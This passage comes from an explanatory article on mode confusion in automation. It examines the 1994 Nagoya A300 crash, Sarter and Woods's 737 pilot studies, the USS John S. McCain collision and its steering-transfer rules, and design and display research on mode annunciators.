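This happened on China Airlines flight 140 from Taipei as it approached Nagoya on 26 April 1994. The first officer was flying by hand. According to the official Japanese account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb. The guidance changed to go-around mode and the thrust increased. The captain noticed and told him to disengage go-around mode. The first officer pushed the column forward to get back down to the glidepath, and then the crew engaged the autopilot, apparently expecting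 it to help.

But the autopilot was in go-around mode, which commands a climb. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* explains that as the first officer pushed, the autopilot compensated by moving the stabiliser towards its nose-up limit. The two inputs largely cancelled out, and the aircraft kept descending. When the crew disconnected the autopilot about half a minute later, the stabiliser stayed where it was. A protection against stalling then increased thrust, which pushed the nose up further because the engines hang below the wings. The captain took over but could not keep the nose down. It rose past 50 degrees, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the NTSB (1994).

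The crew knew they were in go-around mode, which the display correctly showed, but they misunderstood what the mode would do and how to get out of it. They seem to have expected a firm push on the column to override the autopilot. Nothing directly alerted them to the growing conflict between the stabiliser and the elevators.

Airbus had offered a modification in 1993 that would make the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the controls in this mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on the aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Japan blames Airbus and China Airlines for 1994 Nagoya Airport* reports that the Japanese investigators criticised the design of the flight-control computers as well as the pilots' errors and training. Twenty-four years later, the 737 MAX crews also had to pull against a stabiliser that software was moving the other way.

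### What pilots reported and what trainees found hard

Accident reports cannot show how many other pilots have the same gaps in their knowledge. Sarter and Woods, then at Ohio State University, investigated this in three studies of the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. Their ratings were broadly similar to those in an earlier survey by Earl Wiener, in which about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year on the aircraft said its automation still surprised them.

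The pilots' reports of specific incidents were the more useful part of the questionnaire. In 54 reports, the computer rejected data, partly because the airline was using three versions of the software with different entry formats. Another 38 concerned how the system calculated and flew a programmed climb or descent, and 28 described mode changes that the pilot had not commanded.

In one case, a controller told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not update the cruising altitude in the computer. The descent failed to start where the display showed it would. By the time the pilots worked out why, the aircraft was well above its planned path and had slowed from 280 to 190 knots. It then descended at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to that path. Only 15% of the pilots replied to the survey, and those with a story to tell had more reason to reply,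 so it is better evidence of the kinds of surprise that occur than of how often they occur.

Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 over 15 simulator sessions. Problems with basic tasks, such as entering data, mostly disappeared after the early sessions. Later mistakes and questions concerned how the modes worked together. A pilot might correctly describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off but be unable to apply that knowledge to a question about an aborted one.

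### The simulator study of twenty pilots

The third study tested those problem areas directly. Twenty pilots flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with an instructor in the other seat. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits, and six were finishing their conversion training. An observer recorded what the pilots did and asked them questions during quiet periods.

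| Task or question | Result |
|---|---|
| Routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern | Fewer than 6 of 20 had difficulty |
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on | 16 of 20 did not include disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main mode indications during the take-off run | 15 of 20 missed at least one |
| Give the altitude at which go-around mode becomes available | 15 of 20 could not |
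| Leave approach mode after it has locked onto the runway's radio beams | 7 knew no method, and 7 more mixed methods that work with ones that do not |
| Explain how the system controls speed in two kinds of programmed descent | 11 of 20 did not know for one kind, and 12 for the other |
| Explain the effect of losing the glidepath signal below 1,500 feet | 85% could not |

The aborted take-off was the most serious failure. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the levers forward after the pilot pulls them back, so the aircraft may keep accelerating. The pilots only described what they would do and did not carry out the manoeuvre. Some said afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would be ready to.

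Experience helped with some tasks more than others. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once without engaging a mode to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But five of the experienced pilots did not know what the system does if a commanded climb is too steep. Failure rates in ordinary flying are probably much lower, because the researchers deliberately chose situations that cause trouble.

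### Moving between levels of automation

Sarter and Woods found more trouble when pilots moved between levels of automation, from a programmed route to single targets on the panel and back, than when they took manual control. Debates about automation often focus on the switch to manual control.

Suppose a 737 is descending on a programmed path and a controller asks the crew to level off. The quickest way to comply is to use the mode control panel. When the controller lets them continue, they have to decide whether re-engaging the program will return them to the original path. The program still contains its old targets, the panel contains new ones, and the panel's altitude sometimes limits what the program can do. A pilot who switches off the automation and flies by hand has more physical work but no longer has to figure out which targets the automation is using.

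These changes also tend to come during climbs and descents, when crews are busiest. Engineers saw the panel and the keyboard unit as parts of one system, but pilots spoke of them as two and switched to the panel when the keyboard became too much work. When unexpectedly told to descend from 29,000 feet in the simulator, most trainees used the panel, but 79% of experienced pilots reprogrammed the computer, partly because changing to a panel mode would make the active targets harder to follow.

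The comparison with manual control is weaker than the finding about levels. The studies concentrated on the flight management system, and the simulator did not allow hand flying below 1,000 feet, so the studies were unlikely to reveal problems with manual takeovers. The Nagoya and San Francisco accidents suggest that mixing manual and automatic control is particularly dangerous. In both, a pilot was controlling part of the aircraft's motion by hand while relying on a false belief about what the automation was doing with the rest. Drivers face a related problem in cars that offer several levels of automation.

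### How common such accidents are

Endsley cited 26 airline accidents from 1972 to 2013, or about one every 19 months. Some may not have involved a false belief about a mode, and the list leaves out smaller operators and near misses. Calculating a rate per flight hour would also require the number of hours flown in automated aircraft, which rose greatly over those four decades.

The French commission's narrower estimate, based on reported incidents, was that about once every 100,000 flying hours an A320 crew confused the two descent modes and failed to notice for some time. The type had flown about 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which implies roughly 14 such errors, although the real number was probably higher because pilots do not report every mistake. At most one of these errors, near Strasbourg, ended in a crash, so crews seem to have caught nearly all of them in time.

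Woods and Sarter cite a much larger figure, noting that accident analyses attribute about 70% to 75% of aviation mishaps partly to human performance. That figure covers every kind of human error, including many unrelated to modes.

### Weak feedback, poor understanding or poor monitoring

Researchers and investigators disagree about which weakness matters most. If weak feedback is to blame, better displays should prevent most mode confusion. That explanation fits the cruise control in Degani's car, which showed nothing, and the A320's nearly identical digits. It also fits the glidepath signal failure in the simulator study. The only sign of the failure on the main display was that some symbols disappeared, and some pilots took minutes to notice even though they were looking at that display.

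The displays at Nagoya and on the Asiana flight showed the correct mode, and the Nagoya captain understood the label. Eye-tracking studies also suggest that pilots do not always take in the mode a display shows.

Incomplete understanding is a better explanation for those two crews, and some of the evidence for it does not depend on displays. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of automation behaving unexpectedly and asked them why it had happened. They analysed 178 questionnaires. The percentages are for pilots whose explanations were all acceptable.

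| What surprised the crew | Pilots who explained it correctly |
|---|---|
| The aircraft flew through the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | 83% |
| It climbed past a newly selected altitude | 49% |
| It would not turn immediately after take-off | 48% |
| It did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| It missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots did best on the first case because a person flying by hand could overshoot the beam for the same reason. They did worst when the answer depended on calculations hidden inside the flight management computer. Neither rank nor flying hours predicted how well they did. A pilot can use a system for years without learning why it behaves a certain way, especially if it rarely displays that information. Weak feedback therefore contributes to poor understanding, which makes the two hard to separate.

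Poor monitoring explains why the crews did not catch their errors. The Asiana 214 crew could have seen that the aircraft was too slow without understanding HOLD, and the NTSB was right to count monitoring as a separate cause. The Air Inter crew could have compared their altitude with the minimum for their distance from the beacon.

A missed reading only partly explains how the confusion began. The French commission pointed out that nobody can check everything continuously, so people check less often where they trust the system. A pilot who believes the autothrottle is holding the speed has less reason to look at the airspeed indicator. The missed reading also seems more obvious in hindsight, because a reviewer already knows which of the many instruments mattered.

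These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer display would probably have helped the Air Inter crew most. The Nagoya pilots needed either to know how to leave go-around mode or to have an autopilot that disconnected when they pushed on the controls. On Asiana 214, either a better understanding of HOLD mode or a timely look at the airspeed could have prevented the crash.

### Whether the term explains anything

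Some critics think "mode confusion" only renames the error. An investigator sees that a pilot did the wrong thing for the active mode, concludes that the pilot was confused about the mode, and gives that confusion as the cause. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made this kind of argument in 2004 about popular human-factors terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness". Sarter and Woods had some sympathy with it. They called situation awareness "just a label" for several mental processes, and thought researchers should study those processes instead of looking for a better definition.

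The objection is fair when the only evidence of confusion is the error itself, but it is weaker when researchers can predict the error. Sarter and Woods used pilots' reports to choose the situations for their simulator study, and most of the pilots they tested had trouble with several of those situations. The autothrottle problem on Asiana 214 was also predictable. About three years before the crash, an FAA test pilot raised concerns about the same behaviour in the Boeing 787, which has similar autothrottle logic.

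It is difficult to measure what a pilot believes about the mode without changing that belief. Researchers can stop a simulation and ask what mode the aircraft is in, but the pilot then learns from the question that the mode matters. Sarter and Woods preferred to build in events to which a pilot who knew the mode would respond differently from one who was mistaken about it. A pilot who knows the mode may still make a mistake, so researchers also have to ask about the mistake afterwards.

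The Air Inter 148 accident shows the limits of the term "mode confusion". The cockpit recorder captured no discussion of the descent mode, so the recording does not establish whether the crew had the wrong mode in mind or only the wrong number. The Commission of Investigation could recommend changes without resolving this. It asked for the selected descent to appear on the main display, and for the panel to show it in units that pilots could not mistake. Both changes would help with either error.

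## Passing control between stations on the USS John S. McCain

A large ship often has several stations that can steer it, so its crew must know which station is in control as well as which mode is active. In August 2017, a sailor on the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned the wheel and nothing happened, because although the steering worked, control had moved to the console beside him.

### Two ways to hand over control

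In a two-sided transfer, one station offers control and the other accepts it. Pilots do this aloud, with one saying "you have control" and the other replying "I have control". An accidental transfer would require matching mistakes by two people, and both know about the change because they took part in it. The method fails if nobody at the other station can respond.

In a one-sided transfer, a sailor at one station takes control without approval from the sailor who has it. Warships need this option because an attack could destroy the bridge, and sailors elsewhere would then have to steer. But one person can also move control by mistake, and the person who loses it may not notice.

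*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official investigation by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, lists five steering stations on the McCain. Two of them, the helm and the lee helm, were side by side on the bridge. Another, aft steering, was at the back of the ship. The helmsman usually controlled both steering and speed from the helm, but in difficult waters a second sailor at the lee helm took over the speed.

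The rule for transferring steering depended on the mode.

| | Computer-assisted manual | Backup manual |
|---|---|---|
| Path from the wheel to the rudders | Through the steering computer | Through analogue circuits |
| Controls that can steer | Wheels at the helm and aft steering, or touchscreens | Wheels at the helm and aft steering only |
| Transfer to another station | Both stations must act | The other station can take control alone |

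The helm and aft steering also each had a large red override button. Pressing it took control from every other station and gave it to the station where it was pressed.

### False alarms and the choice of backup manual

The stations were part of the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which Northrop Grumman developed for the US Navy. It combined touchscreen controls with radar and digital charts and let as few as three people run a bridge that might otherwise hold a dozen. Technicians installed it on the McCain in 2016.

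Miller, Rose and colleagues at ProPublica investigated the system's history in 2019. It began to crash when combining radar images with data from the navigation computer, and technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the fault. By March the ship's engineers were calling the system unstable. In August it issued 63 alerts, most of them about steering and most quickly cleared. The crew usually responded to problems by restarting it. Senior commanders had waived the requirement to carry a technician with specialised training in the system. The ship was on its way to Singapore, where programmers were due to examine the system.

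By then the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted the automated functions in crowded water. At about 4:35 a.m. on 21 August, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, there was another false alarm. Within a minute or so he ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual.

*HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's digest of the American investigations, reports that Sanchez preferred backup manual because he thought it connected the console more directly to the steering, and because captains of similar ships had told him they preferred it too. The Navy's written guidance gave computer-assisted manual as the normal mode.

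Sanchez was right about the connection, since backup manual bypassed the steering computer. But it also let any other station take over the steering without the helmsman's agreement. The word "manual" suggests a simpler mode, but this one had a transfer rule that the crew did not have in mind. The Navy had done little to explain it. According to Miller and colleagues, the instruction manual left out details of some manoeuvres, and the copy on board was three years out of date.

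### From the transfer to the collision

At 5:19 the McCain was overtaking several merchant ships in the dark, at the entrance to one of the world's busiest shipping lanes. Sanchez saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold course while adjusting speed. Bordeaux had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship alone only six times before that morning. Sanchez ordered the lee helm to take over speed control. Nobody had planned this change, and Bordeaux could remember doing it only once or twice.

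Most of the times and headings below come from the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, whose McCain section is dated 23 October 2017. Headings are measured clockwise from north, so a decreasing heading means a turn to the left.

| Time | Event | Heading |
|---|---|---|
| 5:20:39 | Steering moves from the helm to the lee helm, and the rudders centre | About 230° |
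| 5:20:47 | The lee helm takes control of the left propeller shaft | |
| 5:21:00 | The helmsman reports a loss of steering to the officer in charge of the watch | 229° |
| 5:22:04 | The lee helm takes control of the right shaft | 216° |
| 5:22:07 | The lee helmsman slows the left shaft only | |
| 5:23:01 | Aft steering takes control | About 194° |
| 5:23:16 | The helm takes control back | |
| 5:23:24 | The lee helmsman matches the two throttles | 183° |
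| 5:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again | |
| 5:23:44 | Right rudder has almost stopped the turn | 177° |
| 5:23:58 | The tanker Alnic MC strikes the McCain | |

The crew had to transfer control of each propeller shaft separately, through a menu on the touchscreen. While they were transferring the first shaft to the lee helm, steering control moved there too. The three sailors at the consoles all denied touching anything that could have transferred it. Investigators found no malfunction in the system's logs, and the NTSB concluded that someone had probably taken steering control at the lee helm by mistake. PassageMaker's *NTSB report McCain collision* reproduces this conclusion with the board's 26 other findings.

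Bordeaux moved the wheel slightly left and then slightly right, but the ship did not respond. He had been holding up to four degrees of right rudder against a current. When steering control moved to another station, the rudders centred and the ship began drifting left. To him, this would have looked just like a steering failure.

Both men's screens showed which station was in control, but only in a small box with green letters slightly larger than 12-point type. Neither man noticed that the lee helm had control of the steering. The officers also did not check which station had control, and began sending people to the back of the ship to steer from there.

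Transferring the shafts also separated the throttles, which were normally ganged so that moving one slider on the screen moved both. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman moved only the left throttle. The left shaft's setting fell to 44 revolutions per minute while the right stayed at 87, and the extra thrust on the right pushed the bow left. The lee helmsman later told investigators that he remembered ticking the box that ganged the throttles, but the data showed that they were still separate.

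The rudders were centred for the next 54 seconds, so the throttles most likely caused the ship's rate of turn to double, from about a quarter to half a degree per second. Sanchez saw the rudder indicator at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had produced many alarms that month, and nobody looked at the throttles.

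When aft steering then took control, its console held an order for 33 degrees of left rudder. The rudders began to follow it, which briefly made the turn worse. The Navy faulted the sailor there for not checking the setting first, while Singapore's investigators thought the order was left over from a steering test moments earlier. By the time right rudder had almost stopped the turn, the McCain was across the tanker's path.

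The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after steering control moved to another station. The tanker's bow tore a hole 28 feet (8.5 metres) across, and a compartment where 12 sailors were sleeping or getting up flooded in less than a minute. Ten of them died, and 48 others on the ship were injured. The NTSB put the damage to the McCain at more than $100 million, while the Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History* puts the total at more than $223 million.

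The tanker's crew had little warning. The McCain was not broadcasting its position on the system that merchant ships use to identify one another, and nobody on its bridge radioed that it had lost steering. The NTSB concluded that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time to avoid a collision, but Singapore's investigators thought he should have sounded a warning signal and slowed earlier.

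### The override button

The first step in the ship's procedure for a loss of steering was to press the override button at the helm, which would have solved the steering problem at once. The officer in charge of the watch told the helmsman to go on to the next step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual.

The ship's steering was in backup manual mode until 5:20:39. Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision* quotes the board's finding that the mode changed to computer-assisted manual when the steering moved to the lee helm. This probably happened because the lee helm could not steer in backup manual, which accepted orders only from the two wheels. The captain had chosen backup manual, but the mistaken transfer replaced it, so the officer's decision was based on a mode that was no longer active.

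The helmsman, like many others on board, mistakenly thought the button would send control to aft steering. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when he first reported the problem would have restored his steering and probably prevented the collision.

Accounts differ on whether anyone pressed the button later. Professional Mariner reports that nobody on the bridge ever did. According to Miller and colleagues, a sailor on the bridge pressed it to help after aft steering had taken control, which took control away from aft steering. The Navy's timeline fits the second account, since the helm regained control in backup manual at 5:23:16, 15 seconds after aft steering had taken it.

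A ship in the Houston Ship Channel had a real steering fault during a transfer in 2023. Insurance Journal's *NTSB* (2025) reports that the crew moved control from one side of the bridge to the central helm, and the rudder swung hard to the left. The chief officer repeatedly pressed the normal button for taking control, but it didn't work. After about a minute the master regained control with the emergency override, too late to avoid hitting a moored bulk carrier. gCaptain's *Micro Switch Failure Caused $1.1 Million Houston Ship Channel Collision, NTSB Finds* reports that a small switch in the steering lever at the side of the bridge had probably failed.

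An immediate override would have helped both crews, although only the Houston ship had a broken part. An operator with seconds to act should not first have to work out whether the steering has failed or is under someone else's control.

### What the investigators blamed

The ship turned left before the collision. The helmsman was steering with a physical wheel, and the sailor who slowed one shaft was at the other console. Many people know the collision as one caused by touchscreens, and some accounts get these details wrong. Marketplace's *For US Navy destroyers, old controls might be safer than new tech* (2019), a radio interview with a naval journalist, describes a helmsman who was confused by his touchscreen and turned the ship sharply right when he meant to slow it.

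Steering was available throughout, and the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's ineffective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. It lists the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor, along with the bridge team's loss of situational awareness and failure to follow the emergency procedure.

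There is strong evidence that sailors were poorly trained on the system. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching them to use it had himself received 30 to 60 minutes of instruction. The lee helmsman and the supervisor of the two consoles had come from the USS Antietam, a cruiser with different controls, and Sanchez signed the supervisor's qualification on the supervisor's first day aboard. Sailors could qualify on the McCain without showing that they could transfer steering or thrust between stations, and the ship's written procedures had no instructions for doing so. The technical manual had no explanation of the "ganged" indicator.

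The crew were also tired. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept the night before.

The board found that the touchscreens' design had made the crew's errors more likely. Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* quotes its reasoning that moving each shaft separately was "unnecessarily complex" and that a sailor using on-screen sliders could not feel that the throttles were set differently. A sailor with a hand on two physical levers side by side would have felt the difference.

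But the ship did display the mismatch. When investigators visited a destroyer with the same equipment, they could see its shaft-speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. On the McCain, nobody noticed the mismatch for more than a minute. The crew was focused on the steering, so another display might not have helped much, though a lever in the lee helmsman's hand might have.

The USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer in the same fleet, offers a rough comparison. It did not have the new navigation system, but it had collided with a merchant ship two months earlier, killing seven sailors. One accident cannot show how much the touchscreens added to the risk, but it supports the NTSB's decision to put oversight first. The design still mattered on the McCain, because the menus, separated throttles and small indicator made it easy for a poorly trained crew to make mistakes and hard for them to find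 out why.

The Navy's own investigation placed more of the responsibility on the people aboard. It found that Sanchez had rejected advice to bring a larger and more experienced team to the bridge before entering the strait because he wanted the crew to get more sleep. The Navy also acknowledged in 2017 that nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez and his second-in-command, had been properly trained to use the console during a steering emergency.

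Prosecutors charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped the charge, and he and the chief petty officer both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. By then the Navy had sent all its destroyers new instructions for the system, which warned of accidental transfers and told captains to always divide steering and speed between two sailors. Sanchez had tried to do this, but he made the mistake of ordering an unrehearsed change close to other ships.

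### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. The most direct was to operate destroyers with this system in computer-assisted steering modes except in an emergency. Captains who distrusted the computer would have to give up their preferred mode, but transferring steering would again require action at both stations.

The board recommended written procedures for moving steering and thrust between all the bridge stations, manuals that explained how to gang and separate the throttles, and training standards that required sailors to demonstrate every function. It also asked the Navy to follow an established design standard when modernising marine controls, to tell crews when to use the radio, and to adopt the rest rules that apply to merchant sailors.

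By the time the Navy responded to the board's report, it had already carried out more than 100 recommendations from its own reviews, according to Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019). In 2018, it required captains to certify that their crews could transfer control between stations.

When ProPublica asked about the navigation system four months later, the Navy maintained that it had not played a major role. A spokesman, Commander Clay Doss, said there was "no single cause" and pointed to human error, complacency and overconfidence. He said the Navy was addressing the problems it had found, and officials described steps to fix the complex touchscreen controls. Northrop Grumman defended the system and said it was still working closely with the Navy, which had chosen the company to install the improved version.

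### The return of physical throttles

The Navy's engineers were more openly critical of the design. After the collision, the command responsible for ship systems surveyed crews about their controls, and they most often asked for physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) quotes Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programmes, as saying the Navy had made the helm controls "just overly complex". No Navy specification covered bridge layout, so shipbuilders had considerable influence over it.

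The new levers work alongside the touchscreens. Their positions let anyone on the bridge see whether the two shafts have the same orders, and a mechanical lock can hold the levers together. The levers address the mismatch that sped up the McCain's turn. They would not have prevented the steering from moving to the lee helm, since Bordeaux already had a physical wheel and it no longer controlled the steering. Preventing that transfer depends on the transfer rule, the screens and the training.

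In December 2019, the Navy expected to spend seven years, until about the end of 2026, fitting throttles and simplified touchscreens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones. It planned to start with the USS Ramage in the summer of 2020. Crews train on the equipment ashore before they receive it. DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* describes sailors from the Fitzgerald doing so in May 2023, when their ship was due to get the new version in 2024. It is unclear how many of the 32 ships now have the equipment.

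## Interface design rules for modes

Safety engineers usually try to remove a hazard first. If they cannot, they guard against it, then warn people about it, and rely on training last. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, ranks protections in roughly this order. Applying this ranking to modes gives five rules.

| Rule | Before | After | Evidence that it reduces mode errors |
|---|---|---|---|
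| Remove the mode | Pilots translate a controller's instruction into settings on several devices, each with its own modes | Pilots enter the instruction as a sentence | A small trial of speed and ease of learning, which did not count mode errors |
| Make its inputs visibly different | An A320's descent window shows "33" for a rate and "3.3" for an angle | The window shows "3300" for the rate and "3.3" for the angle | An accident investigation and expert judgement |
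| Block dangerous transitions | An A300's autopilot keeps commanding a climb while the pilot pushes the nose down | A hard push disconnects the autopilot | Accident investigations and expert judgement |
| Announce changes | An MD-11 shows "PITCH" and "IDLE" for several kinds of descent | It names the kind, such as "LATE DESCENT" | Simulator experiments |
| Train people | Pilots read the existing labels after their usual training | They read the same labels after an extra lesson of up to two hours | A simulator experiment that found no statistically clear gain |

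The rules at the top need little from the operator, while those at the bottom work only if someone notices a signal, understands it and remembers what to do. The order is based on expert judgement because no experiment has compared all five rules on one machine.

### Changing the machine

The sentence-based interface in the table was an experimental Honeywell design. Victor Riley, who led the team, described it in Aviation Today in 2005. If a controller told a crew to cross the Farmington waypoint above 23,000 feet, the pilot pressed a key marked CROSS and typed the waypoint's code. The screen then showed the words that could come next, such as ABOVE. Ten pilots using the interface planned and changed a route in about half the time they needed with a graphical planning tool.

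That is good evidence that the interface is quick, but it comes from the designer and does not show that pilots made fewer mode errors. The aircraft also still has modes after they are removed from the keyboard. Its automation has to hold speed either with the engines or by raising and lowering the nose, and pilots may need to know which method it is using when something goes wrong.

If a mode has to stay, its inputs should look or feel different from those of neighbouring modes. After the crash near Strasbourg, Airbus changed the A320's window to show vertical speed in four digits. The difference between 3300 and 3.3 is obvious, but the change helps only a pilot who looks at the window, and the same knob still sets both values. When Riley wrote, Boeing was developing an autopilot panel that went further. Each control had a single function, and direction, height and speed had separate areas,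 each showing the active target and a preview of any new one.

Some mode transitions are dangerous enough that the machine should not make them without a deliberate command. On the MD-80, a 1980s airliner, pilots sometimes adjusted the vertical speed to smooth the last part of a climb. This switched the autopilot to vertical speed mode, which erased the altitude where the aircraft was supposed to level off. The engineers reasoned that a mode that holds a rate of climb does not need a target altitude, but the design made no sense to pilots. According to Riley, it caused a number of aircraft to fly through their assigned altitudes. A safer design would have kept the altitude until the pilot cancelled it.

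Blocking can also trap people in a mode. Many of the 737-300 pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator study could not say how to leave approach mode once it had locked on. Neither pressing the approach button again nor selecting another mode disengages it. A block therefore needs an obvious exit, preferably the action a pilot would try first. The A300 modification did this by responding to a push on the column.

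### What a display has to tell the operator

An operator who shares control with automation needs to know the active mode, its target, why the mode changed, what the automation will do next and who has control. Airliners show some of this on the flight mode annunciator, a row of mode labels on the main flight display. On the Boeing 777, it has columns for the autothrottle, direction and vertical path, with active modes in green and armed modes in white. Another field shows whether the autopilot is on.

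| Information | What the 777's annunciator shows | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Active mode | An abbreviation in each column | A driver forgets that cruise control is on |
| Target | Nothing; the selected speed and altitude appear beside their scales | The Air Inter crew could not see their selected descent on the main display |
| Why the mode changed | Nothing | A crew cannot tell a protection from the result of their own command |
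| What it will do next | Armed modes, without the conditions that activate them | A crew waits for a programmed descent that never starts |
| Who has control | Whether the autopilot is on | A helmsman turns a wheel that no longer steers |

Even the information that the annunciator does show can take work to interpret. Li, Horn and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance*, set out what a 777 pilot must do to find out whether anything is controlling the airspeed:

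1. Read the autothrottle column.
2. Remember that some of its labels, including HOLD, mean that the autothrottle is on but is not controlling speed.
3. If the label is anything other than SPD, move to the vertical column.
4. Check whether the mode there controls speed by raising and lowering the nose.
5. If so, check that the autopilot is on to carry it out.

On Asiana 214, nothing was controlling the speed. The annunciator displayed all the information the crew needed to recognize this, but they would have had to combine three parts of it during a rushed approach.

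### Do pilots read the label?

Adding a clear label is a common response to mode confusion. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well labels work in a study of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots, published in 2007. The pilots were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, according to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000). Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. An experimenter played the other pilot. Afterwards, the pilots took a test of their understanding of the automation.

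*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that researchers made the annunciator show a mode that did not fit the situation three times during the flight. Between 10 and 12 pilots looked at it each time, but only one pilot, on one occasion, realised that the mode was wrong. The false labels did not affect the aircraft, so pilots who were watching its speed and height had no other sign of trouble. This shows that they did not take in the label, but not that they would have missed a real problem.

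In another event, which did have consequences, a controller changed the cruising altitude. When the pilot entered the new altitude, the computer switched to VNAV ALT, a mode that keeps the aircraft level when it reaches the point where it should start descending. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (2023), report that four of the 20 pilots restored the correct mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the mode label but did nothing. Many of those whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

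A more noticeable label could have caught the attention of the remaining seven, but the nine needed to know what VNAV ALT meant for the descent. The 747-400 already draws a box around a new mode for ten seconds.

Overall, the pilots spent 2.5% of their time looking at the annunciator. Their glances at it averaged 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same display. As Mumaw and Billman point out, a pilot can look straight at an indication while thinking about something else, or miss a value they do not expect. Eye tracking gives good evidence that someone did not look directly at a label, but much weaker evidence that they understood it.

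### What crews watch instead

Pilots normally work in pairs, and one may see what the other misses. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker (2006) recorded where both pilots looked during simulated airline flights. Sarter's report gives results for 418 mode changes, 247 commanded by the pilots and 171 made by the automation. Pilots looked at the annunciator within 10 seconds for 47% of the changes and after 10 to 20 seconds for another 13%. They never checked the other 40%. They were about as likely to check changes they had commanded as changes the automation had made.

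The 40% miss rate appears to be an average for individual pilots, because the pilot flying checked 56% of changes and the other pilot 65%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same change only about 15% of the time. The true figure could be higher, since the same thing often distracts both pilots, but it is probably well below 40%.

Björklund and colleagues also found that crews kept track of the automation in several ways and relied little on the annunciator. Other studies in Sarter's report, which the FAA funded, fit that finding. In two experiments in an Airbus A340 simulator, the pilot flying looked at the annunciator 4.7% of the time. In another study, researchers interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what they remembered. The pilots recalled altitude and airspeed well, but they often knew only that a mode was active, not which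 one.

Crews in a NASA simulator paid more attention to their annunciators, with at least one of the two pilots looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. The pilot monitoring glanced at it every 4.1 seconds on average, and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds. The flights were approaches, many with unusual events, so the pilots may have needed to check it more than they would over a whole trip. The studies differ too much in aircraft, tasks and measurements to give one reliable percentage.

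Speed and height instruments reveal a wrong mode only after the aircraft has begun to do the wrong thing. Pilots have good reason to concentrate on them, because speed and height keep the aircraft safe. But they would not have warned the 747 pilots about the coming descent, because VNAV ALT and the correct mode both kept the aircraft level until then.

Sarter's team also spoke with 12 pilots, trainers, designers and safety specialists, who said that pilots tend to look at the panel where they enter a target instead of checking the main display to see what the automation has accepted. The panel and the display can differ, so putting the entry and its confirmation closer together would help more than asking pilots to check twice.

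### Displays that describe behaviour

If pilots mainly watch the aircraft's behaviour, designers could make the annunciator describe that behaviour. Feary, McCrobie and colleagues tested this idea on the MD-11 in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (1998). During a descent, the MD-11's annunciator could show PITCH and IDLE, which mean that the nose's pitch controls the speed and the engines are idling. The same two words covered more than three different behaviours.

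One of these occurs when air traffic control keeps an aircraft high for too long, and the automation then descends faster to get back to its planned path. Another occurs when the planned path is too steep, and the automation holds its speed until the path becomes shallower. In the team's example, the existing annunciator displayed the same words for both, and only the target speed differed. The new version labeled the first LATE DESCENT and the second DESCENT OVERSPEED.

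Twenty-seven MD-11 pilots, in three groups, flew a simulated trip from Portland to Seattle. The researchers stopped the simulator eight times to ask the pilots what the aircraft was doing and what the annunciator would show next.

| Correct answers | Existing display, no extra training | Existing display, extra training | New display, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the next annunciation will be | 79% | 86% | 91% |
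| What the aircraft is doing now | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| The altitude target in the next situation | 64% | 79% | 96% |

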